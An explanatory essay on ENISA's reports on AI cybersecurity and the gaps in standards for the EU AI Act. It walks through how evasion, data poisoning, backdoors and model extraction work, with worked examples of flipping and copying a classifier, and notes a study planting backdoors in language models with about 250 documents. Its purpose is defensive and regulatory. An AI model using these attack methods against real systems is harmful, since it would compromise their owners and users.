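# ENISA on the Cybersecurity of AI and the Gaps in AI Security Standards

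## What did ENISA set out to protect, and why do standards matter?

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU body that advises on the security of networks, software and digital services. The EU set it up in 2004 and strengthened it in 2019 through the Cybersecurity Act. Between December 2020 and June 2023, ENISA published several reports on the security of artificial intelligence, four of which set out the threats, the defences and the state of standards. They deal mostly with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a program has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can corrupt the data it learns from, feed it inputs designed to mislead it, or copy it by sending it enough queries.

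ENISA opened the series with *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which catalogues the parts of an AI system that need protection and the threats to each. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) matches threats with security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, March 2023), written for ENISA, surveys existing and planned standards and looks for gaps. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, June 2023) sorts good practice into three layers: general cybersecurity, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular sectors such as energy or health. ENISA published two case studies alongside it, on medical imaging and on forecasting electricity demand, both listed in Futurium's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*.

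None of the four main reports is legally binding, and following them gives a company no legal protection. In the 2020 and 2021 legal notices, ENISA asks readers not to interpret the text as a legal action of the agency and adds that it may not represent the state of the art. In the two 2023 notices, ENISA instead writes that the publication "does not endorse a regulatory obligation".

The reports carry weight because of who contributed to them. For the 2020 report, ENISA drew on a working group of fifteen experts, including staff from the German and Dutch national cybersecurity agencies, Airbus, Mastercard and several universities. Six organisations were observers, including the Joint Research Centre (JRC), which is the European Commission's in-house science service, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Polemi and Praça were members of the group, and the JRC and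 the Commission commented on drafts of the 2023 standards report. People who write or commission European standards therefore knew ENISA's thinking early, though nothing obliged them to adopt it.

### How a harmonised standard works

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include a cybersecurity requirement, which the Act states in general terms, leaving the engineering detail to standards.

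In its law on standardisation, the European Union (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification for repeated or continuous application "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. It remains voluntary, but it can acquire, in stages, a legal effect that other standards lack.

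The Commission first sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, drafts the standards. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* lists the request as C(2025) 3871. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission and the standards bodies then assess the finished standard against the request. If it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

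According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, systems developed in accordance with that standard get a legal presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that they meet the corresponding requirements. The original wording of the rule, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may take another route, but it then has to show that its own measures are good enough. Some of the committee's documents create no presumption, such as the overview document that StandICT.eu describes, which is purely informative.

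The legal effect of a standard is the reason to check whether a defence works before the standard names it. Suppose a standard prescribed a filter for misleading inputs, and the filter failed against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Every provider that installed the filter would still get the presumption, and buyers and regulators would have grounds to treat the systems as secure. Attackers would also learn from the standard which filter to expect across many products.

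There are two fair replies to this worry. First, a standard need not prescribe a defence. It can require providers to assess their risks and test their systems, though this works only if the tests can expose a defence that fails. Second, the law allows for correction. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard falls short of the law, and the Commission must then decide what to do. But an objection may well come after providers have built products to the standard. Waiting to set a standard also causes problems, because without one each provider argues its own case and regulators have no common basis for judging them. The choice is still open, as a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for public comment in May 2026.

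### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Three attacks matter most for the question of standards. The cases that ENISA gives for them are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

In evasion, an attacker makes a small change to a model's input to cause a large change in its output, without altering the model or its training data. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. ENISA compares it to an optical illusion for the algorithm, and gives the example of someone projecting images onto a house so that a self-driving car brakes suddenly.

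A small calculation shows how slight changes to the inputs can flip a classifier's decision. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the item if the total is positive. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an item scores +0.2. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every other input by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.3. The score falls from +0.2 to −0.1, so the classifier rejects the item.

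If the inputs are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is hard to see. Any change above 0.02 would be enough, because the weights have a combined size of 10 and 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Random noise is almost harmless by comparison. If each input moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01 (0.0003 times the square root of 1,000). So a system can pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change. The attacker's effect also depends on the number of inputs. With ten inputs, each weighted as before, the attacker could shift the score by only 0.003.

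The attacker can use much the same method on real neural networks, even though they are not linear. A model's gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each input, and in the linear case it is the list of weights. Under evasion, ENISA lists a separate sub-threat for attackers who know enough about a model to use its gradient.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data or the model itself so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning only degrades a system, for instance by labelling many dog pictures as cats. A backdoor, by contrast, changes the system's behaviour only when a chosen pattern appears. In ENISA's 2020 example, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" to a surveillance system's training data. Later the attacker walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with that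 pattern, and no alarm goes off. A check on ordinary images could easily miss the backdoor.

Model extraction means learning a model's parameters, or copying its behaviour, by querying it. ENISA classes it as an "oracle" attack, in which someone sends carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. Oracle attacks also include attempts to recover training data or to find out whether a given record was part of it. An attacker could copy the linear classifier above if it returned its exact score for every query. They would set all inputs to zero to learn any constant term, then set one input at a time to 1 and work out its weight from the change in score. After 1,001 queries, they would have a perfect copy and could use it to carry out the evasion attack above. ENISA likewise describes oracle attacks as possible first steps towards evasion or poisoning. Extracting the parameters of a large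 neural network would be harder, and the attacker would need more queries if a service returned only "accept" or "reject".

### The 2020 threat report

ENISA began by distinguishing three ways AI relates to cybersecurity. AI systems need protection against attack; defenders can use AI, for example to analyse malware; and criminals can use it to crack passwords or run fake social media accounts. The 2020 report concentrates on protecting AI systems because, ENISA argues, only a secure AI system should be used for security work. These categories partly overlap because ENISA also counts attacks that subvert existing AI systems as malicious use of AI.

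ENISA adapted its method from its general work on cyber threats, first identifying what has value and then asking how it could fail. To identify these assets, it followed a machine-learning system through a lifecycle of twelve phases. An organisation defines a business goal, collects data, explores it, cleans it and converts it into numbers, and selects the features that matter. It then chooses a model, trains it and tunes the settings that the model cannot learn in training. It may also start from a model trained by someone else, which is called transfer learning. Finally, it deploys the model, monitors and retrains it as conditions change, and assesses what the business has gained.

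The lifecycle is useful because an attack can enter a system long before it does damage. In the shorter, ten-stage lifecycle of its 2021 report, ENISA placed evasion and oracle attacks in a single stage, the monitoring of a model already in use, but placed poisoning in eight stages. A provider that examines only the finished model will therefore overlook many of the stages where poisoning can occur.

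From the twelve phases ENISA derived six classes of asset. The examples in the table come from its annexes.

| Asset class | What belongs to it | One threat to it | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw, labelled, training and test data | Backdoor patterns in training data | Integrity |
| Models | Algorithms, parameters, trained models | Adversarial examples | Integrity, availability |
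| Actors | Data owners, developers, cloud and model providers | Insiders who leak or sabotage | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Processes | Data collection, labelling, training, tuning | Backdoors in models from third parties | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Environment and tools | Cloud services, software libraries, processors | Floods of traffic that block a service | Availability |
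| Artefacts | Access lists, data policies, model designs | Manipulated access lists | Integrity |

ENISA listed 74 threats to these assets in eight categories: nefarious activity, eavesdropping and hijacking, physical attacks, unintentional damage, failures or malfunctions, outages, disasters, and legal threats. The list extends well beyond hacking to include unrepresentative data, missing documentation and dependence on a single supplier. Some threats, such as mislabeling data, appear more than once because they can be accidental or deliberate.

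The breadth of ENISA's threat list makes it harder to use, because evasion and poisoning each appear under several overlapping names. For instance, "data poisoning", "model poisoning", "label manipulation" and "backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets" are separate entries, and the reader has to work out how they relate. The treatment of harm is also coarse. For each threat, ENISA recorded the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, then inferred effects on ten further properties, including robustness, safety and explainability. Loss of integrity is a factor in all ten inferences. Because evasion and poisoning both attack integrity, the scheme can hardly distinguish their consequences, and it does not measure how severe either would be.

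ENISA called the security of the AI supply chain "of paramount importance" and wanted an EU ecosystem for secure AI that would cover the whole chain. Few organisations build an AI system alone. Most buy data from brokers, rent computing power, use open software libraries or adapt models that others have trained. A firm with little data might train such a "teacher" model a little further. If the teacher contains a backdoor, the firm's model may inherit it, however well the firm protects its own systems. However, a footnote to the report's lifecycle chapter assumes that the data sources are already secure, while the annex lists compromised data brokers as a threat.

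ENISA's report described who might attack AI systems, from criminals and states to business competitors, but did not rank how likely each was to attack. It left most of the work of identifying vulnerabilities to later studies of specific uses of AI, and covered threats to cloud and network infrastructure only briefly. Polemi and Praça later acknowledged that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 report fully covered the AI lifecycle, the infrastructure around it or the supply chain.

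The 2020 report sets out no defences. ENISA called for the development of an "AI toolbox" of concrete mitigation measures and said that robust systems needed more research. It also observed that the security of AI had so far been little studied in standards work. ETSI took up part of the task by issuing a document on ways to mitigate the threats ENISA had identified, according to The Fast Mode, a telecoms trade publication. That document was not itself a standard, because it came from a group that Bezombes and colleagues describe as doing "pre-standardisation" work. ENISA followed with its own list of controls in December 2021.

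## How well do the defences that ENISA listed work?

ENISA compiled its 2021 list of defences from reading and interviews, not from experiments. It gathered more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and identified 40 commonly used algorithms with help from its expert group. Starting from the 2020 threat report, it identified which threats apply to those algorithms and which weaknesses the threats exploit. It took the defences from research papers and two general security catalogues, ISO 27001/2 and NIST 800-53.

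ENISA listed six main threats, seven sub-threats and 37 controls. The main threats are evasion, poisoning, oracle attacks, leaks of models or data, compromised software components, and failures of the application. Eleven of the controls are organisational, such as keeping documentation and an inventory of systems. Another 10 are technical, such as analysing risks and securing test environments, and the other 16 are specific to machine learning. ENISA included the organisational and technical controls because, it argued, the machine learning controls alone would give only a partial picture of the work needed.

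ENISA links each threat to a control through a vulnerability, and an annex names techniques from the literature for most of the specialised controls. The table shows some of these chains.

| Threat | Vulnerability | Control | Technique named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No training on adversarial attacks | Add adversarial examples to the training data | Adversarial training |
| Evasion | Abnormal inputs go undetected | Use tools that detect adversarial examples | Detector subnetworks |
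| Evasion | Design takes little account of evasion | Choose a more resilient model design | Defensive distillation |
| Poisoning | Poisoned samples go undetected | Clean the training data | Data sanitisation, RONI |
| Poisoning | Model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient model design | Bagging |
| Poisoning | No check for poisoning | Test the model after evaluation | STRIP |
| Oracle | Poor management of access rights | Give each user the fewest rights needed | Access permissions |
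| Oracle | Outputs reveal too much | Reduce the information the model gives | Gradient masking |
| Oracle | Private information is retrievable | Apply differential privacy | Randomisation |

These chains help a project team find a relevant control but don't show how well it works. Some are nearly circular. For example, "no training on adversarial attacks" is the absence of the control listed beside it. ENISA cited research for the techniques but gave no success rates.

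*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a later check on ENISA's list. Many of the defences it reviews have not been proven to work. Engineers adopt them because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Defences against evasion

In adversarial training, developers show the model misleading inputs together with the correct labels. They choose the model's parameters, θ, to solve this problem:

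min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker changes the input by δ, and ε is the largest change allowed. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause on one example. E is the average over the data, so developers minimise the average worst-case loss. Finding the exact maximum for a large neural network takes too much computation, so developers approximate it by taking several small steps that raise the loss, pulling the change back whenever it exceeds ε. They repeat this throughout training, which makes the method slow.

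The linear classifier described earlier shows why the method can work and how it can reduce accuracy on ordinary items. An attacker could shift the classifier's score by 0.3, enough to make it reject an item that scored +0.2. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 inputs carry most of the useful signal, and training teaches the classifier to ignore the other 900. The item's score might drop to 0.15, but the attacker can now shift it by at most 0.03 (100 inputs × a weight of 0.01 × a change of 0.03), so the attack fails. But the classifier will now misclassify ordinary items that it could recognise only from the 900 inputs it ignores.

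Results on real networks follow the same pattern. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares image classifiers on ordinary and attacked images. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard models classify more than 99% of the ordinary images correctly but almost none of the attacked ones. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an adversarially trained model with about 94% accuracy on ordinary images and about 74% on attacked ones. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images on a simple task.

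Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing tiny optimal changes. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may do no better against a large crop than a model without that training.

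NIST considers adversarial training one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The second is randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, it is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the input below a certain size. The third is formal verification, which proves that no change within a given limit alters a particular network's result for a particular input. Smoothing reduces accuracy and usually provides its guarantee for only some inputs, while verification scales poorly to large networks. ENISA's annex includes "randomisation" but names neither smoothing nor formal verification.

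ENISA lists defensive distillation. Developers train one network, then train a second on the first one's class probabilities instead of on plain labels. The second network's output barely responds to small changes in its input, so the gradients an attacker calculates are of little use. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the defence, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. The earlier test had used attacks that predated distillation, so it was little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

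ENISA also cites a detector subnetwork by Metzen and colleagues, a small network attached to the main model and trained to recognise adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed it and nine other detection methods. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both networks at once. According to NIST, later work showed that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.

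ENISA's bibliography lists both Carlini and Wagner papers, but the annex gives no warning beside distillation or detectors. ENISA says only that distillation "may allow" networks to deal better with evasion, and it acknowledges in its conclusion that adaptive attackers can bypass some controls, without saying which. A broken defence may still stop an unskilled attacker, which is a reason to keep it in a survey. But a reader choosing from the annex cannot tell that adversarial training had survived serious testing by 2021 and distillation had not.

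Gradient masking has the same weakness. It hides or distorts the gradient that many attackers use, and it is the only technique ENISA lists for reducing the information a model reveals. NIST reports that researchers defeated several such defences with an attack built to get past them. Some attacks need only the model's final labels, not the gradient, and recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

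### Defences against poisoning

Poisoning that makes a whole model worse is the easier kind to catch. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), ordinary testing will reveal it if the test data are representative, the incoming data stay stable and the developers seldom update the model. Spam filters and malware scanners do not meet these conditions because their developers must keep retraining them on new data. NIST records several large campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. ETSI also suggests measuring accuracy for each class, because damage to one class can disappear in an overall average.

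Data cleaning is meant to remove poisoned records before training. In one method that ENISA names, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), the developer trains a model with and without a given record and discards the record if it lowers accuracy. Repeating this for every record takes a lot of computation. RONI also misses well-made backdoors, because they don't lower accuracy on ordinary data.

Other cleaning methods look for unusual records. NIST found that they work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. In one study of malware classifiers, two such methods failed against backdoors whose poisoned records all had correct labels. There is also a theoretical limit, because without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, a pattern that a classifier links with "policeman"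 could be an attacker's trigger or part of a real uniform.

Bagging limits the damage from poisoned data without having to detect it. Developers train many models on different samples of the data and take a majority vote. A stricter version trains each model on a separate part of the data, so that each record affects only one model. If 70 of 100 models accept an input, an attacker with 19 poisoned records can change at most 19 votes, which still leaves a majority of 51 to 49. That majority is guaranteed, but each model learns from only a hundredth of the data and is likely to be less accurate.

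ENISA also recommended enlarging the training set to dilute the poisoned data, but warned that this helps less against backdoors. Research on language models supports this warning. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models had learned from far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant. Still, 250 records would be enough to reach all 100 voting models in the example above.

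STRIP, the last of ENISA's techniques here, looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's predictions. The defender blends an input with many other images and records how the model labels each blend. Blending obscures an ordinary picture, so the labels vary. If the picture contains a backdoor trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's chosen label. The difference shows up in the labels' entropy, a measure of randomness, which is 0 bits if every blend gets the same label and about 3.3 bits if the labels spread evenly over ten classes.

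ENISA recommends running STRIP before a model goes into use and regularly afterwards. But STRIP detects triggers in inputs, so a defender who has no triggered images before launch will see nothing suspicious. It makes more sense as a filter on live inputs, but delays matter most there, and ENISA notes that STRIP may slow a system greatly and be infeasible for large datasets. Blending could also destroy a trigger spread faintly across the whole image, in which case the labels would vary as they do for a clean picture. NIST raises a related concern that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

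Given these limits, controlling who can alter the data looks more dependable than searching it for poison afterwards. ENISA's list includes checks on data sources, access rights and integrity, and NIST recommends similar measures against targeted poisoning. These measures cannot help much when a developer collects text from the open internet, where anyone can publish.

### Defences against model extraction

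Access control deals with the simplest form of theft, copying the model's files. In ENISA's example, a user who is allowed to submit inputs should not be able to see the model's configuration. This rule does not stop a paying customer from learning the model's behaviour through permitted queries.

A classifier can make those queries less useful by returning only the predicted class and not its probability, as ENISA suggests. If the earlier linear classifier returned only "accept" or "reject" instead of its exact score, an attacker could still move one input up and down to find where the decision flips. About ten queries locate that point to one part in a thousand, so the attacker could still copy the classifier, but would need roughly 10,000 queries instead of 1,001. ENISA acknowledges that an attacker may get around the control with more queries and that minimal information has often been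 enough.

NIST cites work showing that exact extraction of a model is impossible, and that building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. Researchers have nevertheless extracted decision trees, logistic regression models and neural networks from online services. These findings are compatible because the computational difficulty applies to the general problem, while an attacker may need only a copy that is good enough for one purpose. Providers can limit queries or look for suspicious patterns, but NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can circumvent these measures.

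Large-scale distillation is also a form of extraction, in the sense that it copies a model's behaviour through queries. The procedure resembles defensive distillation, except that someone trains a new model on the outputs of another organisation's model. It does not reveal the original parameters, and the copy may match the original only on the kinds of question its maker asked. Developers also legitimately distil their own models into smaller versions, so the technique alone does not prove an attack. A provider has to judge who is sending the queries and whether its terms allow that use.

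Differential privacy, which ENISA lists under oracle attacks, protects something else. It requires a training method M to behave almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In this formula, ε measures privacy loss, not the size of an attacker's change. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who studies the result therefore learns little about whether that person was in the data.

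The result here is the trained model itself. The guarantee covers the records, not the secrecy of the model, so it would still hold if a company published every parameter. NIST accordingly states that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction. ENISA blurs this distinction by advising readers to weigh "the need for data or model protection" before using differential privacy.

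Even for data, the strength of the protection depends on ε. NIST's example is the 2020 US census release, which used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the formula allows a ratio of about 330 million, which is hardly a limit. The actual privacy may be much better than this worst case, so NIST recommends testing it with simulated attacks. Smaller values of ε give stronger guarantees but usually make models less accurate.

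### ENISA's three cautions

ENISA's first caution in 2021 was that there is "no silver bullet" for attacks specific to machine learning, because adaptive attackers may bypass some controls, though defences can still make attacks harder. The evidence supports both statements, but how much harder varies widely. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, and NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. NIST therefore wants developers to test against strong adaptive attacks, not just well-known ones.

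ENISA's second caution was that researchers did not generally evaluate defences in a standardised way. It called for common benchmarks and wanted someone to enforce them, so that organisations would use the methods that perform best. This understated what already existed for image classifiers. RobustBench had started in 2020, and ENISA's bibliography includes the Croce and Hein paper that introduced RobustBench's standard set of attacks. Defences against poisoning and extraction are harder to compare because the results depend on how much data the attacker controls or how many queries the provider allows.

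These two cautions are also in tension, because a benchmark must run the same attacks against every defence, whereas an adaptive attacker designs a new attack for each one. A score of 74% therefore means that the tested attacks failed on 74% of the images. A better attack could lower that figure but not raise it. Benchmarks can expose weak defences and rank the others, but a good score guarantees robustness only if a proof supports it.

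ENISA's third caution was that controls often reduce performance. *Artificial Intelligence*, its notice announcing the report, opens with the question of how to deploy controls without hampering performance. The CIFAR-10 figures show that the trade-off depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a standard model classifies 99% of ordinary images and no attacked images correctly, while a robust one classifies 94% and 74% correctly. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attacks exceed about 6% of inputs.

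Average accuracy is a poor guide when one successful attack could cause a crash or let an intruder through. The robust model may then be worth using even if attacks are rare. ENISA advised organisations to match their defences to the threat facing each application, and did not recommend a single set of controls for all of them.

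## Which gaps did ENISA find, and did it want new standards?

If the right defences depend on the application, a standard cannot just give every provider the same list. In March 2023, ENISA published a report on what standards could do, written mainly for standards bodies and the public authorities that regulate AI. Bezombes and colleagues surveyed published, draft and planned standards, concentrating on the bodies whose work can become harmonised standards: ISO and IEC internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. They then compared the standards with the security needs of machine learning and with the AI Act, which was still a draft.

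Bezombes and colleagues could examine only some of the work on AI standards. One catalogue already listed more than 250 documents, and they thought it probably missed many others. They also found it almost impossible to get documents still in development, so they could judge those only by their titles. Unpublished drafts may therefore have already covered some of the gaps they reported.

### AI as software

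The report mainly argues that AI is in essence software, so what applies to software can apply to AI if someone explains how. Bezombes and colleagues pick out three general standards. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 is a catalogue of measures it can choose from. ISO 9001 covers quality management, or how an organisation controls the processes behind its products. It is relevant to poisoning because an organisation that controls the quality of its data is more likely to notice tampering.

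Bezombes and colleagues use poisoning as their example. Software quality standards already include measures against data manipulation, but the word "poisoning" doesn't appear in them, so an AI developer could overlook them. They suggest guidance explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation and that the existing measures deal with it "at least to some extent".

A log of who changed which file could expose an insider who relabels training images, but it would not help with web pages that were already poisoned when the developer collected them.

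### Where general standards fall short

An ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate applies to an organisation, not to a system. It shows that a company runs its management processes properly, but that company could still sell an image classifier that fails when an attacker shifts each pixel by 0.03. According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. Bezombes and colleagues therefore want an analysis of each system as well. They say two existing documents could support it: an ETSI method for analysing threats and risks, and ISO/IEC 15408, which contains criteria for evaluating the security of IT products.

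Bezombes and colleagues also say that the opacity of AI models "might" hinder the usual methods of quality assurance. A software engineer can often trace a fault to a line of code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on many parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Bezombes and colleagues add that AI systems include hardware and infrastructure, which need their own guidance.

**Traceability.** A developer who discovers that a data supplier sold poisoned records needs to know which models were trained on them. ISO 9001 helps an organisation trace its processes, but tracing data and components throughout their life is harder because data come from many sources and change along the way, and developers reuse components that others have built. Bezombes and colleagues call traceability an issue across most threats. They conclude that several standards and drafts cover it well, but that it remains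 largely unaddressed "in practice". If so, getting developers to use existing standards might achieve more than writing another one.

**Metrics and tests.** Machine learning systems make some mistakes even when nobody attacks them, and they accept too many inputs for anyone to test every one. Existing standards did not fully account for either fact. Bezombes and colleagues suggest that users could detect an attack by monitoring precision (the share of flagged items that are real cases) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). They acknowledge that this works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones.

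Suppose a scanner sees 100 bags with weapons in a day and normally flags 95 of them, a recall of 95%. An attack that hides 40 more weapons would cut recall to 55%, which the operator would easily notice. An attacker who uses a backdoor to get one weapon through would cut it only to 94%, and recall typically varies by about two points a day by chance alone. To calculate recall, the operator would also need another way to find out which bags held weapons.

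**Assessors.** For some high-risk systems, an outside organisation called a notified body checks whether they comply with the law. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and set out the skills that auditors, certifiers and testers of AI systems need. They warned that unqualified bodies could make bad assessments and distort the market. For example, an assessor who knew only older attacks would have approved defensive distillation, a defence that newer attacks defeated.

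### Techniques still in research

In the report's best-known claim, from the executive summary, Bezombes and colleagues write that some aspects of cybersecurity are still being researched and therefore "might be not mature enough to be exhaustively standardised". This wording is tentative and does not rule out partial standards.

The main text is firmer. In it, ENISA writes that in some areas standards bodies cannot yet adapt existing standards or fully define new ones. But it accepts that a first version is sometimes possible, and cites a 2021 ISO/IEC technical report on the robustness of neural networks. It expects such documents to need regular updates as research advances. Neither passage shows that ENISA opposed having standards on these subjects.

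Bezombes and colleagues give four examples of active research: adversarial examples, evasion attacks, ways of measuring and certifying robustness, and the particular problems of poisoning in machine learning. They also repeat ENISA's earlier complaint that researchers' results are often not comparable.

Bezombes and colleagues write most about continuous learning, in which a system retrains on data it receives while in use. An attacker can easily poison such a system because its operator can hardly check the data in real time. A high-risk system of this kind would need continuous checks on its data, risks and behaviour, and perhaps continuous certification. They consider this possible in principle, but say that how to do it is still a research question.

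Bezombes and colleagues connect the immature techniques to Article 15 of the draft AI Act, which required, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". They write that the unfinished research affects the first two and "might constitute standardisation gaps", depending on how the EU organises conformity assessment. They don't explain why it depends on this, but a plausible reason is that an incomplete standard does less harm if providers can justify their own measures than if assessors check everyone against a fixed list.

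ENISA's 2023 report does not mention model extraction in this passage, although it lists it elsewhere among attacks on confidentiality. This is probably because the draft article did not name it either. Legislators later extended the article's list. The omission is not evidence of whether ENISA thought defences against extraction were ready, so attributing either view to the report would be an inference.

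### The eight recommendations

Bezombes and colleagues address one recommendation to all organisations and three to standards bodies. They present the other four as preparation for the AI Act without saying who should carry them out, though most of this work would fall to EU and national authorities.

| Addressee | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| All organisations | 1. Use common terms for AI security, including a classification of attacks |
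| Standards bodies | 2. Write guidance on applying software security standards to AI, and monitor areas where the technology is not ready |
| Standards bodies | 3. Reflect the features of machine learning in standards, including metrics, tests and traceability |
| Standards bodies | 4. Connect the committees on cybersecurity with those on AI |
| Those preparing for the AI Act | 5. Base security requirements on an analysis of each system and, where needed, on standards for its sector |
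| Those preparing for the AI Act | 6. Fund research, for example on countermeasures to adversarial attacks, and promote benchmarks |
| Those preparing for the AI Act | 7. Support standards for the tools and skills of assessors |
| Those preparing for the AI Act | 8. Keep the AI Act consistent with other EU cybersecurity law |

The fourth recommendation addresses the risk of duplicated work. CEN and CENELEC have one joint committee for cybersecurity and another for AI, and robustness is relevant to both. If each committee wrote its own robustness standard, a provider might face two different tests for it.

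ENISA wanted new standards, or new content in existing ones, on metrics, testing, traceability and the competence of assessors. It wanted guidance on much of the rest, and more research on countermeasures to adversarial attacks. In its eight recommendations, ENISA does not ask any standards body to prescribe adversarial training or any other named defence. *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, ENISA's press release for the report, also calls for standards on aspects specific to AI, "such as the traceability of data and testing procedures".

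Much of what ENISA recommended was to write guidance or do research before standards could be adopted. A legal commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (2023), simplifies this by listing the adoption of technical standards for AI security infrastructure among the recommendations, which makes it sound as though suitable standards were already available for companies to adopt.

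### The framework report of June 2023

Three months later ENISA published its framework report. The European Commission had asked for help identifying good practice and finding out what national authorities required. Polemi and Praça expected that standards for the AI Act would probably not be ready before the Act entered into force, and wanted to give organisations something to use in the meantime. ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?* describes the report as a step-by-step guide for national authorities and the AI community.

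The first of the framework's three layers covers the computers, networks and services that host an AI system, and relies on ordinary risk management and certification. The second covers AI itself, using ENISA's earlier lists of threats and controls and adding social threats such as bias. The third collects advice for the energy, health, car and telecommunications sectors. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would secure its servers under the first layer, check the training images for poisoning under the second, and follow EU guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices under the third.

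Polemi and Praça end their discussion of the first layer with a list of challenges. They warn that evaluating an AI product against a static set of requirements "can quickly become outdated", and want risk management and conformity assessment to continue throughout the system's life. They also write, "No new standards or legislative instruments are needed", and call instead for targeted guidelines, best practices and tools for evaluating the cybersecurity and trustworthiness of AI.

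### Do the two reports conflict?

Read literally, ENISA's March and June publications contradict each other. In March ENISA recommended standards for the competence of assessors, after finding no adequate ones, but in June it published a statement that no new standards were needed.

The statement's position in the report narrows the conflict, because the first layer concerns general cybersecurity, where Bezombes and colleagues also thought that existing standards could meet much of the need if guidance were added. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because the list is about the extra demands of AI systems, and the sentence also mentions the evaluation of AI cybersecurity.

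By "new", Polemi and Praça may have meant that nobody needed to start standards beyond those already in progress. They list several AI standards then under development in an annex, and in their executive summary they assume that standards will support the Act. If so, the reports largely agree on metrics, testing and traceability, since ISO and IEC were already working on all three.

They still differ over assessors. ISO and IEC were preparing a project on auditors of AI management systems, but Bezombes and colleagues were unsure it would be enough. Polemi and Praça themselves write that the methods needed to develop certification schemes for AI products "are not available yet". Whether those methods are written as a standard or a guideline has legal consequences. Under the draft Act, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements through a harmonised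 standard or a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, but not through a guideline alone.

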